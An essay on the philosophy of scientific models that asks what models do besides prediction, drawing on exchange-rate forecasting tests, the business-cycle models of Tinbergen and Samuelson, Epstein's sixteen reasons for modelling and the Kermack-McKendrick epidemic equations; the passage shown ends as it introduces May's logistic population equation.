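# What models are for besides prediction, and which of those purposes AI timeline and risk models serve

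## What is a scientific model, and when does it predict?

A scientific model is a simplified stand-in that people work with to learn about something else. It may be an object, a diagram, a set of equations or a computer program. Engineers put a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to study the airflow around a real one. Ecologists use a pair of equations to describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall. The part of the world that the modeller wants to reason about is called the model's target system, though a few models don't have one.

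Philosophers of science and working modellers have argued for decades that models have purposes besides forecasting, although forecasting is the most familiar one and many people think it is the only one. The question now matters in practice because researchers build models of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach certain abilities and how it might do harm, and it is hard to judge such a model without knowing what it is for.

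### Outputs and claims

Suppose a town has 100,000 people, and a planner multiplies the population by 1.02 for each year ahead, which gives about 122,000 people after ten years. The town is the target system. The 2 per cent growth rate is a parameter, a number that the planner has to supply, from past censuses or by guesswork. The assumption that the town grows at a perfectly steady rate is an idealisation, which means that the modeller knows it is false but makes it to keep the model simple or to isolate one factor.

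The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes two ways of idealising. One is to leave out whatever seems irrelevant, as when a model of the planets' orbits ignores nearly everything about a planet except its position at a given time. The other is to distort, as when a physicist treats ice as frictionless although it has a little friction. Many models do both. An idealisation differs from an approximation, which describes the real thing inexactly, as when someone gives the period of a wall clock's pendulum as roughly two seconds. Someone who assumes the pendulum has a weightless string is describing an imaginary pendulum, hoping that what is true of it is nearly true of the real one.

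That hope can fail, and checking it takes separate work. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through a tank cannot multiply the resistance they measure by a hundred to get the real ship's resistance. The relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear, so engineers have to study it separately.

The planner's figure of 122,000 is likewise only the result of a calculation until the planner uses it to make a claim. The planner might make a conditional projection that if growth stays at 2 per cent, the town will have about 122,000 people in ten years. Or the planner might forecast that the town will have about 122,000 people in ten years. If the main employer closes and a third of the residents leave, the forecast will be wrong, but the projection will still hold because it only covered the case where growth stayed at 2 per cent. In his lecture *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008), who builds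 social simulations, says that one of the chief merits of a written-down model is that anyone can see what follows from its assumptions, then change them and see what follows instead. Those results are all conditional, and a forecast adds the claim that the assumptions will hold, or hold closely enough. Modellers blur this difference when they say that a model "predicts" whatever number comes out of it.

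### What counts as a prediction

Some specialists in social simulation have urged their colleagues to use the word "predict" more strictly. By their definition, a model predicts when people can use it to reliably anticipate, with useful accuracy, well-defined facts that the modeller does not yet know.

A model is reliable if it works under conditions somebody can state, since otherwise nobody knows when to rely on it. A fact is well defined if people can check it without dispute once the result is known. It may be a number, the direction of a trend, or the non-occurrence of an event. How accurate a prediction must be depends on who uses it. A two-degree error in a predicted temperature hardly matters to someone choosing a coat, but it may ruin a fruit grower on a night near freezing. Predictions about the future are called forecasts, but a model can also predict facts that are already true,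 as when Urbain Le Verrier calculated in 1846 where astronomers should look for Neptune.

The hardest condition to meet is that the modeller must not already know the facts. A model with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost any record, so a good fit to existing data is weak evidence. The usual safeguard is to set the parameters on one part of the data and test the model on the rest. This helps less than it seems to, because the modeller usually has access to the rest as well, and can adjust a failed model and test it again, or drop it and publish another. Suppose twenty worthless models each have an independent one-in-twenty chance of matching the held-back data by luck. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and a model that matches is the one likely to be published. It is therefore sensible to suspend judgement on a model until it has been tested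 on data that its maker could not have seen.

### Exchange rates against a rule of no change

Economists learned how far fit and prediction can part from a test of their own models of exchange rates. The major currencies began to float freely in March 1973, and within a few years several models had appeared that accounted for their movements reasonably well after the fact. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, took three of them, all special cases of one equation:

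s = a₀ + a₁(m − m′) + a₂(y − y′) + a₃(r − r′) + a₄(π − π′) + a₅T + a₆T′ + u

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, m the logarithm of the money supply, y the logarithm of real income, r the short-term interest rate, π expected long-run inflation and T the accumulated trade balance. Primes mark the foreign country, the a's are parameters, and u is what the equation leaves unexplained. In the simplest of the three models, prices adjust at once, and a₄, a₅ and a₆ are zero. In the second, prices are sticky, meaning they adjust slowly, and only a₅ and a₆ are zero. The third keeps every term.

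The benchmark was a random walk, a forecasting rule that contains no economics and predicts that the rate at every future date will equal today's.

Meese and Rogoff estimated each model on monthly data up to November 1976 and computed the exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added one month of data at a time through June 1981, re-estimating the parameters and repeating the computation each time. They did this for the dollar against the mark, the pound and the yen, and against a trade-weighted average of currencies. Their main measure of accuracy was the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Because they worked in logarithms, the result is roughly a percentage.

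Meese and Rogoff also gave the models a large advantage by using the true values of their inputs. To compute next June's exchange rate, the equation needs next June's money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The models' errors therefore could not be blamed on poor forecasts of those inputs.

In the main version of the test none of the three models had a smaller error than the random walk, for any of the currencies at any horizon. Nor did the models do better when price levels replaced money supplies in the equation, a change meant to protect them from the erratic demand for money in those years. These are the errors at twelve months in that variant, in per cent:

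| Dollar against | Random walk | Flexible prices | Sticky prices | Sticky prices and trade balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted average | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The models sometimes beat the random walk. The sticky-price model did so on the rate between the yen and the mark at twelve months, with an error of 16.0 per cent against 19.4. The fullest model did about 2 per cent better on the trade-weighted dollar when Meese and Rogoff used the past year's inflation to measure expected inflation. But they tried so many variants that one would expect a few wins.

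*The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983), a companion study, tested whether the models had failed because their parameters were poorly estimated from only a few years of data. It imposed a wide range of parameter values drawn from theory and earlier research, and the models still did badly at horizons up to a year. This suggests that the equations themselves were wrong or that the relationships shifted during the decade. Meese and Rogoff could not identify a single main cause.

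The random walk's error of 18 per cent on the yen after one year makes it no use to most people who need to know the rate. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, points out that the original work showed only that the random walk was no worse than the models, not that it was better, and that the models seemed to do better at horizons beyond two years. At horizons of up to a year, though, the result had held up for a quarter of a century, which surprised Rogoff.

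Meese and Rogoff ran their test in retrospect and supplied the true inputs, so they tested only whether the models gave the correct exchange rate for a known money supply and known interest rates. Strictly speaking, this is conditional projection rather than prediction. It is easier than forecasting, so a pass would have proved little about the models' ability to forecast, and their failure is hard to excuse.

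Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a model of this family now fits the dollar well if it includes measures of global risk and demand for liquid assets. It fitted poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and they credit better monetary policy for the improvement. The finding is informative about what moves currencies, but it concerns fit, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have used the model to forecast.

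### Why prediction became the standard

People trust tests like this one partly because a prediction leaves little room for self-deception. Two mid-twentieth-century arguments went further and made prediction central to what a theory is.

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and particular facts. For example, it is a law that the volume of a balloon of gas at constant pressure is proportional to its absolute temperature. From this law and the particular fact that somebody warmed the balloon from 300 to 330 kelvin, we can deduce that its volume grew by a tenth. The same deduction is an explanation if we make it after seeing the balloon swell, and a prediction if we make it beforehand. Hempel's *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962)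 still describes both explanation and prediction as deduction from laws and particular facts.

This symmetry thesis is attractive because it limits what counts as an explanation. After a war or a market crash, almost anyone can tell a story that makes it look inevitable. Hempel and Oppenheim require that the story's premises would have led us to expect the event if we had known them in time. If the premises fit peace just as well, they do not explain why there was a war.

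The economist Milton Friedman took a related position in a 1953 essay on method. Critics complained that economic theory misdescribed business, since real managers do not work out the cost and revenue of each additional unit before deciding how much to make. Friedman replied that every theory's assumptions are false to some degree, so a theory should not be rejected just for having false assumptions. He argued that the assumptions need only be close enough to the truth for the theory's purpose, and that the only way to tell whether they are is to check the theory's predictions.

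The essay's best argument concerns falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body falls a distance s = ½gt² in t seconds, where g is about 32 feet per second per second. The formula works well for a solid ball dropped from a roof, although the air there presses at 15 pounds per square inch. It fails badly for a feather in the same air, and noticeably for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air there is much thinner. We can't judge whether 15 pounds is close enough to zero by inspecting the assumption alone. We have to weigh the formula's errors against those of rival theories and the effort that greater accuracy would take. Friedman applied the same reasoning to profit-seeking firms. Those whose decisions stray far from the profitable ones tend to lose money and close, so the survivors behave roughly as if they had calculated which decisions were most profitable.

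Against anyone who would throw out a model merely because it is unrealistic, this seems to me decisive.

It helps less in a new situation. A good record with balls dropped from roofs is no guide for someone about to drop a feather for the first time, who would do better to consider air resistance. Friedman held that a statement of where a theory works is part of the theory, and that experience extends this statement. That is fair, but the person dropping the first feather doesn't have that experience yet. Friedman's essay also may not have a single thesis. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, the philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki finds that it mixes ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients, from which readers can assemble several different positions.

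### Where explaining and predicting come apart

The gas laws are the usual example of prediction without explanation. In 1662 Robert Boyle published the law that, at constant temperature, the pressure of a fixed quantity of gas times its volume stays roughly constant. People could use it to predict pressures and volumes long before physicists agreed that gases consist of molecules in motion. By Hempel and Oppenheim's account, deducing a particular balloon's behavior from such a law explains that behavior, but most people would also want to know why gases follow the law.

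The later explanation was itself an idealisation. The standard version assumes that molecules never collide with one another, although real ones do so all the time. Friedman would have been content that this false assumption did no harm to the predictions, but we also learn something about gases from it. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber that takes the case from the philosopher Michael Strevens, concludes that collisions matter little to pressure times volume.

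Many theories also explain events they cannot predict. Epstein points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but cannot predict when or where the next one will occur. Electrostatics explains lightning but cannot predict where the next bolt will strike. Evolution explains how species arise, but biologists still cannot predict next year's strain of flu.

A defender of the symmetry thesis can reply that plate tectonics does predict what it explains, which is that earthquakes happen and that they cluster where plates meet. The theory neither predicts nor explains the date of the next earthquake, though perhaps one could deduce the date too with complete knowledge of the strain in the rock. This reply may well save the thesis as a point of logic, but it does not justify the everyday inference that modellers usually meet, that a theory which cannot predict the date has explained nothing.

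The exchange-rate models can be defended in the same way. Rogoff grants that they capture the direction in which currencies respond to central banks. When news leads markets to expect higher interest rates, the currency tends to rise, though other influences outweigh this effect over the following months. In *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, Engel, Mark and West proposed judging the models partly on evidence like this, including how they respond to economic announcements, as well as on their forecasts. The models don't help an importer who needs next year's exchange rate, but they may be very useful to a central banker who wants to know what an announcement will do to the currency tomorrow. A model that forecasts poorly can therefore still be worth having for other uses.

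## What does it mean to call models mediators between theory and the world?

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science treated models as by-products, usually of theories. On the syntactic view, a theory is a set of sentences in a formal logical language, and a model is something that makes those sentences true. For example, if we let the mathematical symbols in the kinetic theory of gases refer to billiard balls instead of molecules, the billiard balls are a model of the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel and Rudolf Carnap thought that such models had some teaching or aesthetic value but that science could do without them, because the theory already contains all the relevant information.

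The semantic view, a later rival, defines a theory as a family of models rather than a set of sentences. These models are usually understood as mathematical structures. Newtonian mechanics, for example, consists of all the systems that obey Newton's laws, such as two spheres attracting each other in empty space. Models are important on this view, but only as members of a theory. When philosophers did not tie a model to a theory, they tended to tie it to data, as with the smooth curve an astronomer draws through a planet's observed positions after discarding faulty observations.

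Mary Morgan, a historian of economics, and Margaret Morrison, a philosopher of physics, believed that both pictures missed much of what scientists do with models. In *Models as mediating instruments* (1999), they argued that models are partially independent of theories and of the world, which is why people can use them to investigate both. Their account covers how people build models, how models function, what they represent and how people learn from them.

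### The pendulum

Suppose someone wants to measure g, the acceleration of a freely falling body, by timing a ball on a string. Newton's second law gives the equation

ℓθ″ = −g sin θ

where ℓ is the length of the string, θ is its angle from the vertical, and θ″ is the angle's acceleration. The equation is awkward to solve, so physicists replace sin θ with θ, which is nearly the same for small angles. The ball then completes a swing every T = 2π√(ℓ/g) seconds, and rearranging gives g = 4π²ℓ/T². A ruler and a stopwatch are now enough to find g.

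This formula holds exactly only for an idealised pendulum, with a weightless string, a ball with no size, no air and a vanishingly small swing. A real pendulum that swings ten degrees to each side takes about 0.19 per cent longer, so an experimenter who ignores the difference will get 9.77 metres per second per second instead of the true 9.81. A steel ball three centimetres in radius, hanging a metre below the pivot, needs further corrections of about 0.04 per cent for its size and about 0.015 per cent for the buoyancy of the air. Drag, the stretching of the string and the movement of the support may matter too.

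Newton's theory helps the experimenter calculate each correction but does not specify which ones matter for this pendulum. The experimenter has to know about string, steel and air to identify those. The finished model therefore contains more than the theory, and it represents both the regular oscillation described in the theory and the object hanging in the laboratory.

In her chapter *Models as autonomous agents* (1999), Morrison asks how models can inform us about the world when they rest on assumptions we know to be false. There is a fairly satisfying answer for the pendulum, because physicists know how the ideal pendulum differs from a real one and can calculate how much each difference matters.

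Theory was less useful for describing the flow of water or air past a solid body. If we treat the fluid as frictionless, the equations are manageable but imply that a body in a steady flow meets no drag, which is plainly wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists had equations that included friction, but nobody could solve them for most practical shapes. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl, who had studied flow in a water tank, proposed dividing the fluid into a thin layer next to the surface, where friction matters, and the region outside it, where we can ignore friction. The equations for each region are manageable. Morrison uses the case to argue that a model can draw on a theory even when nobody can derive the model from that theory alone.

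### What partial independence adds

A model built with ingredients from several sources can help people apply a theory where the theory leaves details open, and can help them learn about cases outside the data. It could not do the first if it only restated the theory, or the second if it only restated the data. Morgan and Morrison infer that this partial independence from both makes a model an instrument.

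The economist Paul Anand, reviewing the volume in *A manual of model behaviour* (Times Higher Education, 2000), complained that this link was "more often stated than argued for". Anand also worried about the editors' habit of calling models autonomous, which comes close to treating them as agents. The word is best taken as a figure of speech, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it.

Anand has a point about the link between the pendulum model and Newton's laws. The model's independence explains why it can hold information that the laws lack, but its dependence on them matters just as much. Without the laws, 4π²ℓ/T² would be a number calculated from a length and a time, and we would have no reason to call it the acceleration of a falling body.

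### Building a business cycle

The historian of economics Marcel Boumans compares making a model to baking a cake without a finished recipe. In *Progress in Economics*, Boumans and Herfeld list the possible ingredients: theoretical notions, metaphors, analogies, policy views, mathematical techniques, data and stylised facts, which are rough regularities economists want a model to reproduce. The modeller has to make them work together, and may end up with something quite different from the original plan.

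Boumans's main example is the work of Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist with a training in physics who wanted to explain why economies boom and slump. The available theory of equilibrium described economies at rest, so it was little help. Tinbergen had an early success with shipping. When there are too many ships, freight rates fall and owners order fewer new ones, but a ship takes about two years to build, so the fleet responds to conditions two years earlier. If x is the amount by which the fleet exceeds its normal size, then

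x′(t) = −k x(t − 2)

where x′ is the fleet's rate of growth and k measures how strongly owners respond. If k is about 0.785 per year, a regular wave solves the equation, and its period is four times the building time, or eight years. That was about the length of the business cycle as Tinbergen saw it. The two-year delay came from shipyards, the owners' behavior from economic common sense, and the method of looking for waves from physics.

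An economy as a whole has no single building time, so Tinbergen turned the procedure round and looked for suitable mathematics before giving it an economic meaning. In 1935 he proposed a general equation for the price level p:

Σ aᵢ p(t − tᵢ) + Σ bᵢ p′(t − tᵢ) + Σ cᵢ ∫ p dτ = 0

The three sums cover past prices, past rates of change and accumulated past prices. Tinbergen required the solution to be a long, steady wave. This implies that the c's add up to zero, since otherwise the accumulated prices would outweigh everything else during a long wave. The model's contents were therefore limited by a mathematical requirement rather than a discovery about prices. Boumans calls this mathematical moulding. Anand explained in Times Higher Education that a formalism makes some things easy to express and others difficult.

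### Learning by building and manipulating

Tinbergen learned much from the equations that failed. He added various terms, such as one for speculation, to a production delay, and most combinations gave cycles of the wrong length or needed an unrealistic delay. Nobody could have learned this by looking at a finished model. Morgan holds that we generally learn more from building and using a model than from looking at it.

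Paul Samuelson's 1939 model of national income shows what people can learn by manipulation. The government spends 1 unit in each period, households spend a share α of the previous period's income, and firms invest β times the latest rise in household spending. National income Y is the total:

Yₜ = 1 + α(1 + β)Yₜ₋₁ − αβYₜ₋₂

Starting from zero income, different values of α and β give these results:

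| α | β | Income in successive periods | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | Income settles at 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 2.25, 2, 1.88 | Waves die away |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1, 2.8, 4.84, 6.35, 6.63, 5.30, 2.60, −0.69 | Waves grow |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1, 5, 17.8, 56.2, 168.8 | Income grows without limit |

Few people would guess from the equation that it can behave in four different ways. Samuelson mapped which values of α and β lead to which behavior, so an economist with rough estimates of the two could see what kind of economy they implied.

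The negative income in the third row is a reason not to apply the model directly to a real economy, because no country's total spending can fall below zero.

### Surprise and confoundment

Samuelson's waves may be unexpected, but anyone can trace them to the assumptions. When income growth slows, so does growth in household spending, and firms cut their investment. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that this holds for mathematical models in general. Their results can surprise users, who can in principle always explain them from what they put in. An experiment can also confound the experimenter by producing a result that existing theory cannot explain.

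Morgan's example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. Each student received a card stating the most they would pay as a buyer or the least they would accept as a seller, and the students then haggled in pairs. Chamberlin found a lower average price and more sales than standard theory implied, and came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium.

Haggling can produce extra sales. Suppose one buyer will pay up to 70 and another up to 45, while one seller will accept no less than 30 and another no less than 55. At a single market price of 50, only the buyer at 70 and the seller at 30 trade. But if the buyer at 70 happens to meet the seller at 55, and the buyer at 45 meets the seller at 30, both pairs can trade.

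Chamberlin set the rules and the prices on the cards, but the students were free to behave in ways he had not foreseen. Morgan attributes much of the difference between experiments and models to their materials. An economic experiment contains people making economic decisions, as the economy does, while a model consists of mathematics or some other substitute. This makes it easier to draw conclusions about the world from an experiment, although Morgan grants that behavior in a classroom may not carry over to a real market. An experimenter can also control participants so tightly that they cannot do anything unexpected. Mäki sees less of a difference and argues that models and experiments both represent the world by resembling it.

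Modellers get results that confound them only when they compare a model with something outside it, as Meese and Rogoff did with exchange-rate models.

### Models as artefacts

Morgan and Morrison still give representation a large part in how we learn from models, while the philosopher Tarja Knuuttila gives it a smaller one. On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, models are artefacts that help us gain knowledge in many ways, and representing a target is only one of them. People make models to reason with, and what they can learn depends partly on whether the model is, say, a diagram, an equation or a tank of water.

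The hydraulic model of an economy that Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn built around 1949 illustrates this. Coloured water stands for money and flows through transparent tanks and pipes, so a user can open a valve and watch the effects spread. The electric motor that pumps the water back to the top represents nothing in an economy, but the machine would not run without it. Equations can have such parts too. Tinbergen's method allowed terms with no economic meaning, provided they helped produce the right kind of wave. Equations can also be too hard to work with. Economists in the 1930s struggled with those that combined delays and rates of change, because mathematicians had not yet worked out a general theory of them.

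Knuuttila's approach accounts for such parts without assuming that they stand for something. It fits well with Axel Gelfert's work on using models to explore new subjects, and with Wendy Parker's proposal to judge models as tools. But representation is still necessary, because someone who wants to learn about Britain's economy from the machine has to know which tank stands for what.

### Is the semantic view enough?

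Defenders of the semantic view reply that it already covers the cases Morgan and Morrison collected. Their view is about what kind of thing a finished model is, so the source of its ingredients doesn't matter. The solutions of Tinbergen's shipping equation, for example, form a mathematical structure like any other and can belong to a family of structures.

This works well for the pendulum, which belongs to Newtonian mechanics. It works less well for the shipping equation, because there was no accepted theory of business cycles in 1931. A philosopher can widen the family to include the equation, but membership means little if every useful structure qualifies. Besides, Morgan and Morrison mainly wanted to know how people build and use models, which we can't learn from a definition of theories.

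### Measuring and thinking

Morrison later argued, more boldly, that models can themselves function as measuring instruments. Getting a realistic value of g from a pendulum requires a detailed model of it, so the model may seem as much a part of the apparatus as the string. Boge, in *Models*, rejects this inference because something can be indispensable to a measurement without measuring anything. An example is the coffee maker in a laboratory where the only technician who can operate the equipment cannot work without coffee.

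For Boge, a measuring instrument is a physical device whose state changes because the measured thing changes. Mercury rises in a thermometer because the tea is hot. In a very small cup, the thermometer cools the tea, and a computer simulation can correct the reading for this. But the tea does not act on the simulation as it acts on the mercury, so Boge counts the correction as an inference. Similarly, physicists who measure the mass of the top quark, a particle that decays almost at once, can reduce their uncertainty by building a detector with finer cells, which changes their physical contact with the decay products, or by improving their simulations, which changes only what they infer from that contact.

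Boge would call models cognitive instruments. They help people understand things and act successfully, and can do so even if they are false in many respects, as the ideal gas law does for engineers.

The objection seems right about measurement, but it doesn't undermine most of Morgan and Morrison's account. Boge agrees that scientists need a model to know what their instruments measure, and that measurements can overturn models. Physicists gave up the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, partly because Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment found no sign of it.

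### Independence and truth

A model can be independent of theory and still be false, as an astrologer's chart is. Tinbergen's work shows how hard it can be to tell whether we have learned anything about the world from a model. He required his equation to produce waves, so its waves were no evidence that real economies generate cycles by themselves. Boumans calls this built-in justification. The modeller puts known facts into the model during construction, and the finished model then appears to confirm them.

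Ragnar Frisch, a Norwegian economist, saw a further difficulty. Waves of this kind keep a constant height only if a parameter has one exact value, and no measured quantity is ever known to be exactly that. In 1933 Frisch proposed instead that the economy's own waves die away and that random shocks keep starting new ones:

y(t) = Σ Q(t − tₖ)eₖ

Here y is production, eₖ is the size of the shock at time tₖ, and Q is the fading wave that follows a single shock of size one.

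The Russian statistician Eugen Slutzky had already shown that waves may not need an economic mechanism. Slutzky took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery loan and added up every run of ten consecutive digits. Neighbouring totals share nine of their ten digits, so the series rises and falls gradually and looks much like a business cycle. Irving Fisher, an American economist, doubted in 1925 that there was a cycle to explain. Fisher pointed out that any series is sometimes above its average and sometimes below, and that nobody calls the changes in a gambler's luck a Monte Carlo cycle.

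Tinbergen, Frisch and Slutzky could all produce plausible waves, from quite different sources. In the following decades economists increasingly came to believe that the shocks come from outside and that the economy would otherwise grow steadily, but how the waves looked could not have settled the matter. Slutzky's totals did establish the more modest point that waves in a series of figures are not enough to show that something is producing a cycle, whatever the truth about economies turns out to be.

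## What reasons besides forecasting have modellers given for building models?

Morgan and Morrison asked how models are useful, but modellers have more often listed what models are useful for. The best-known list comes from Epstein's 2008 lecture. Sceptics often asked Epstein why anyone should model at all and, once he had answered, whether the model could predict.

### The models people already use

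Epstein's favourite reply to the first question was that the questioner was a modeller too. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic, a war or a migration would unfold is running some model. That model is implicit because it isn't written down, so nobody can inspect its assumptions, check that they are consistent or work out what follows from them. When people asked Epstein whether he could validate his model, he would ask whether they could validate theirs. On this view, our only choice is whether to make our models explicit.

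Suppose a town had 100 new cases of a disease last week and 200 this week. One official assumes that weekly cases will keep rising by 100, and another assumes they will keep doubling. They may argue about closing the schools and think they disagree about the value of schooling. If they write down their assumptions, they will find that they disagree about how fast the disease will spread. The first expects 1,000 new cases in the eighth week from now, and the second expects 51,200. For next week, the first expects 300 and the second 400, so they can soon find out who is closer.

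Lade (2019) makes a similar point about everyday life, where we use mental models to guess what a house would sell for or to work out why a cake went wrong. Lade also describes all communication as building and sharing mental models, which makes the term so broad that it covers most of thought. Epstein's argument depends only on the narrower claim that the officials' expectations rest on assumptions about how the disease spreads, which is clearly true.

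This is a good answer to a critic who compares an explicit model with no model, but it doesn't show that the explicit model is better than an experienced person's judgement. A doctor who has worked through several outbreaks may know things about the town that nobody has managed to put into an equation. The written model's advantage is that other people can find its faults. They can also vary its parameters systematically, which Epstein doubts anyone can do with a mental model. He grants that policy still requires judgement, and that a model can only make that judgement better informed.

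### Sixteen reasons

Epstein then lists sixteen reasons for building a model other than prediction. He gives them in no particular order, and the four groups below are not his:

| What the reason serves | Epstein's reasons |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Explain; illuminate core dynamics; suggest analogies between dynamic processes; illuminate core uncertainties; reveal the apparently simple to be complex, or the reverse |
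| Directing research | Guide data collection; discover new questions; test how robust a prevailing theory is by perturbing it; show that prevailing wisdom conflicts with the available data |
| Informing decisions | Bound outcomes to plausible ranges; offer options in a crisis, almost in real time; demonstrate trade-offs or suggest efficiencies; discipline the policy dialogue |
| Teaching or persuading | Promote a scientific habit of mind; train practitioners; educate the general public |

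Models can reveal analogies, because very different processes can have the same equations. The electrical force between two charges and the gravitational force between two masses both fall with the square of the distance, so a mathematical result about one often carries over to the other. Epstein wonders whether revolutions, religions and inventions spread as diseases do. If so, the people who study them could use existing theory from epidemiology.

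### Deciding what to measure

Epstein argues that theory often comes before data collection, and that without a theory scientists may not know what data to collect. Many people suppose that scientists work in the opposite order, collecting data first and then building a model to account for it.

Epstein's main example is radio. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell wrote equations for electricity and magnetism which implied that an oscillating electric current gives off waves that travel at the speed of light. Nobody had noticed any such waves apart from light, so nobody had a reason to build a detector. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz made sparks jump across a gap in one circuit and found that they set off small sparks in a separate loop of wire some distance away. Epstein also mentions general relativity, which implied that gravity bends light. To check this, astronomers had to photograph stars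 close to the sun during a total eclipse, which they would otherwise have had little reason to do.

These are strange examples of a reason other than prediction. Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves, a well-defined fact he did not know, just as Le Verrier's calculation predicted Neptune. Epstein leaves room for this by saying that he means prediction in a "bald sense", which he compares to a crystal ball. Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, still object that a good model leads scientists to expect something they have not yet seen, and that such predictions are what demonstrate its power. They seem to be right about Maxwell, since his equations guided Hertz by predicting radio waves.

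A model can also guide data collection by showing which unknowns are worth investigating. The standard model of epidemics does this, and it is also Epstein's best example of a model that illuminates core dynamics.

### How large does an epidemic become?

The model comes from Kermack and McKendrick's *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927). It divides a population into the share S who can still catch the disease, the share I who have it and can pass it on, and the share R who have recovered or died. *Confinement tonicity on epidemic spreading* gives the equations in a simple form, which measures time in units of the average infectious period:

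dS/dt = −R₀SI

dI/dt = R₀SI − I

dR/dt = I

R₀ is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. It is a different quantity from R. New infections occur at the rate R₀SI, and infected people recover or die at the rate I, so the number of infected people grows only while R₀S is greater than 1. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the outbreak grows only if R₀ is above 1. As people become infected, S falls, and the outbreak begins to shrink when S reaches 1/R₀.

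We can find how many people catch the disease in the end without solving these equations. *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine* does it by following a single person. Let z be the share of the population who are infected over the whole epidemic. Each of them has, on average, R₀ contacts that would infect a susceptible person, and these contacts fall at random on the whole population. The average person therefore receives R₀z of them. When contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−R₀z), and the people who receive none are the ones who escape. It follows that 1 − z = exp(−R₀z), or

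z = 1 − exp(−R₀z)

If R₀ is 2, for example, the solution is about 0.8. The average person then receives 1.6 infectious contacts, and the chance of receiving none is exp(−1.6), or about 20 per cent, as it should be. Here are the solutions for several values of R₀, assuming that only a few people have the disease at first:

| R₀ | Share infected in the end | Share no longer susceptible when the outbreak starts to shrink |
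|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | – |
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |

A rise in R₀ from 0.9 to 1.1 turns a handful of cases into an epidemic that reaches almost a fifth of the population, while a rise from 2.9 to 3.1 only increases the final share from 93 to 95 per cent. Someone who thinks of a disease as simply more or less contagious would not expect this difference.

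People always keep catching the disease after an outbreak starts to shrink, because those who are ill at that point go on infecting others. Kermack and McKendrick proved, as *The Threshold Theorem of epidemiology* explains, that if the number of susceptible people starts slightly above the threshold, about twice the excess will catch the disease. In a town of 100,000 with an R₀ of 1.1, the threshold is about 90,900 susceptible people, so the excess is about 9,100. The theorem gives roughly 18,200 cases, compared with 17,600 from the equation for z.

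Kermack and McKendrick thought that many populations might live close to the threshold density for some disease, according to extracts in the University of St Andrews' *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. If such a population keeps growing without an epidemic, its excess over the threshold grows too, and the eventual epidemic will be worse because of the delay.

The last column of the table also gives the share of the population that a health service would need to immunise beforehand to stop the disease from taking off. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* applies the formula, 1 − 1/R₀, to R₀ estimates of 1.4 to 1.8 for COVID-19, and finds that immunising between 29 and 44 per cent would have been enough. Many other estimates were higher, and an R₀ of 3 would raise the requirement to 67 per cent.

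Few epidemiologists would use the equation for z to forecast a real epidemic, because it assumes that people carry on as normal while their neighbours fall ill. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* finds that models with this assumption misjudge both how easily a disease spreads and how many people it finally infects. The equation also assumes that everyone mixes at random. *Beyond R0* shows how the results change when some people infect many more others than the rest do. If four infected people in five infect nobody and the fifth infects ten, R₀ is still 2, but the chance that a single first case leads to an epidemic drops from about 80 per cent to about 17 per cent.

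The threshold still holds after this change. If the fifth person infects only four others, R₀ is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out, just as in the original model. Epstein means this sort of result when he says a model can be wrong by an engineer's standards and still illuminate core dynamics. He groups the epidemic equations with Hooke's law for springs and the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey. Experienced scientists know these are approximate but still use them to form their students' basic intuitions.

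A health department can also use the model to decide what to measure, without forecasting anything. When R₀ is close to 1, it is worth measuring precisely, because the final share of people infected nearly doubles between 1.1 and 1.2. When R₀ is about 3, greater precision adds little, and the department would do better to find out whether people will stay at home when they are ill.

### A simple rule with erratic results

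In the 1970s the ecologist Robert May drew attention to an equation that shows how the apparently simple can be complex. It describes an animal population that breeds once a year:

x′ = rx(1 − x)

Here x is this year's population as a share of the most the habitat could hold, x′ is next year's, and r is the number by which the population would multiply each year without crowding. The factor 1 − x represents crowding, which reduces growth as the habitat fills. Someone with a pocket calculator can calculate a century of this population's history in a few minutes.

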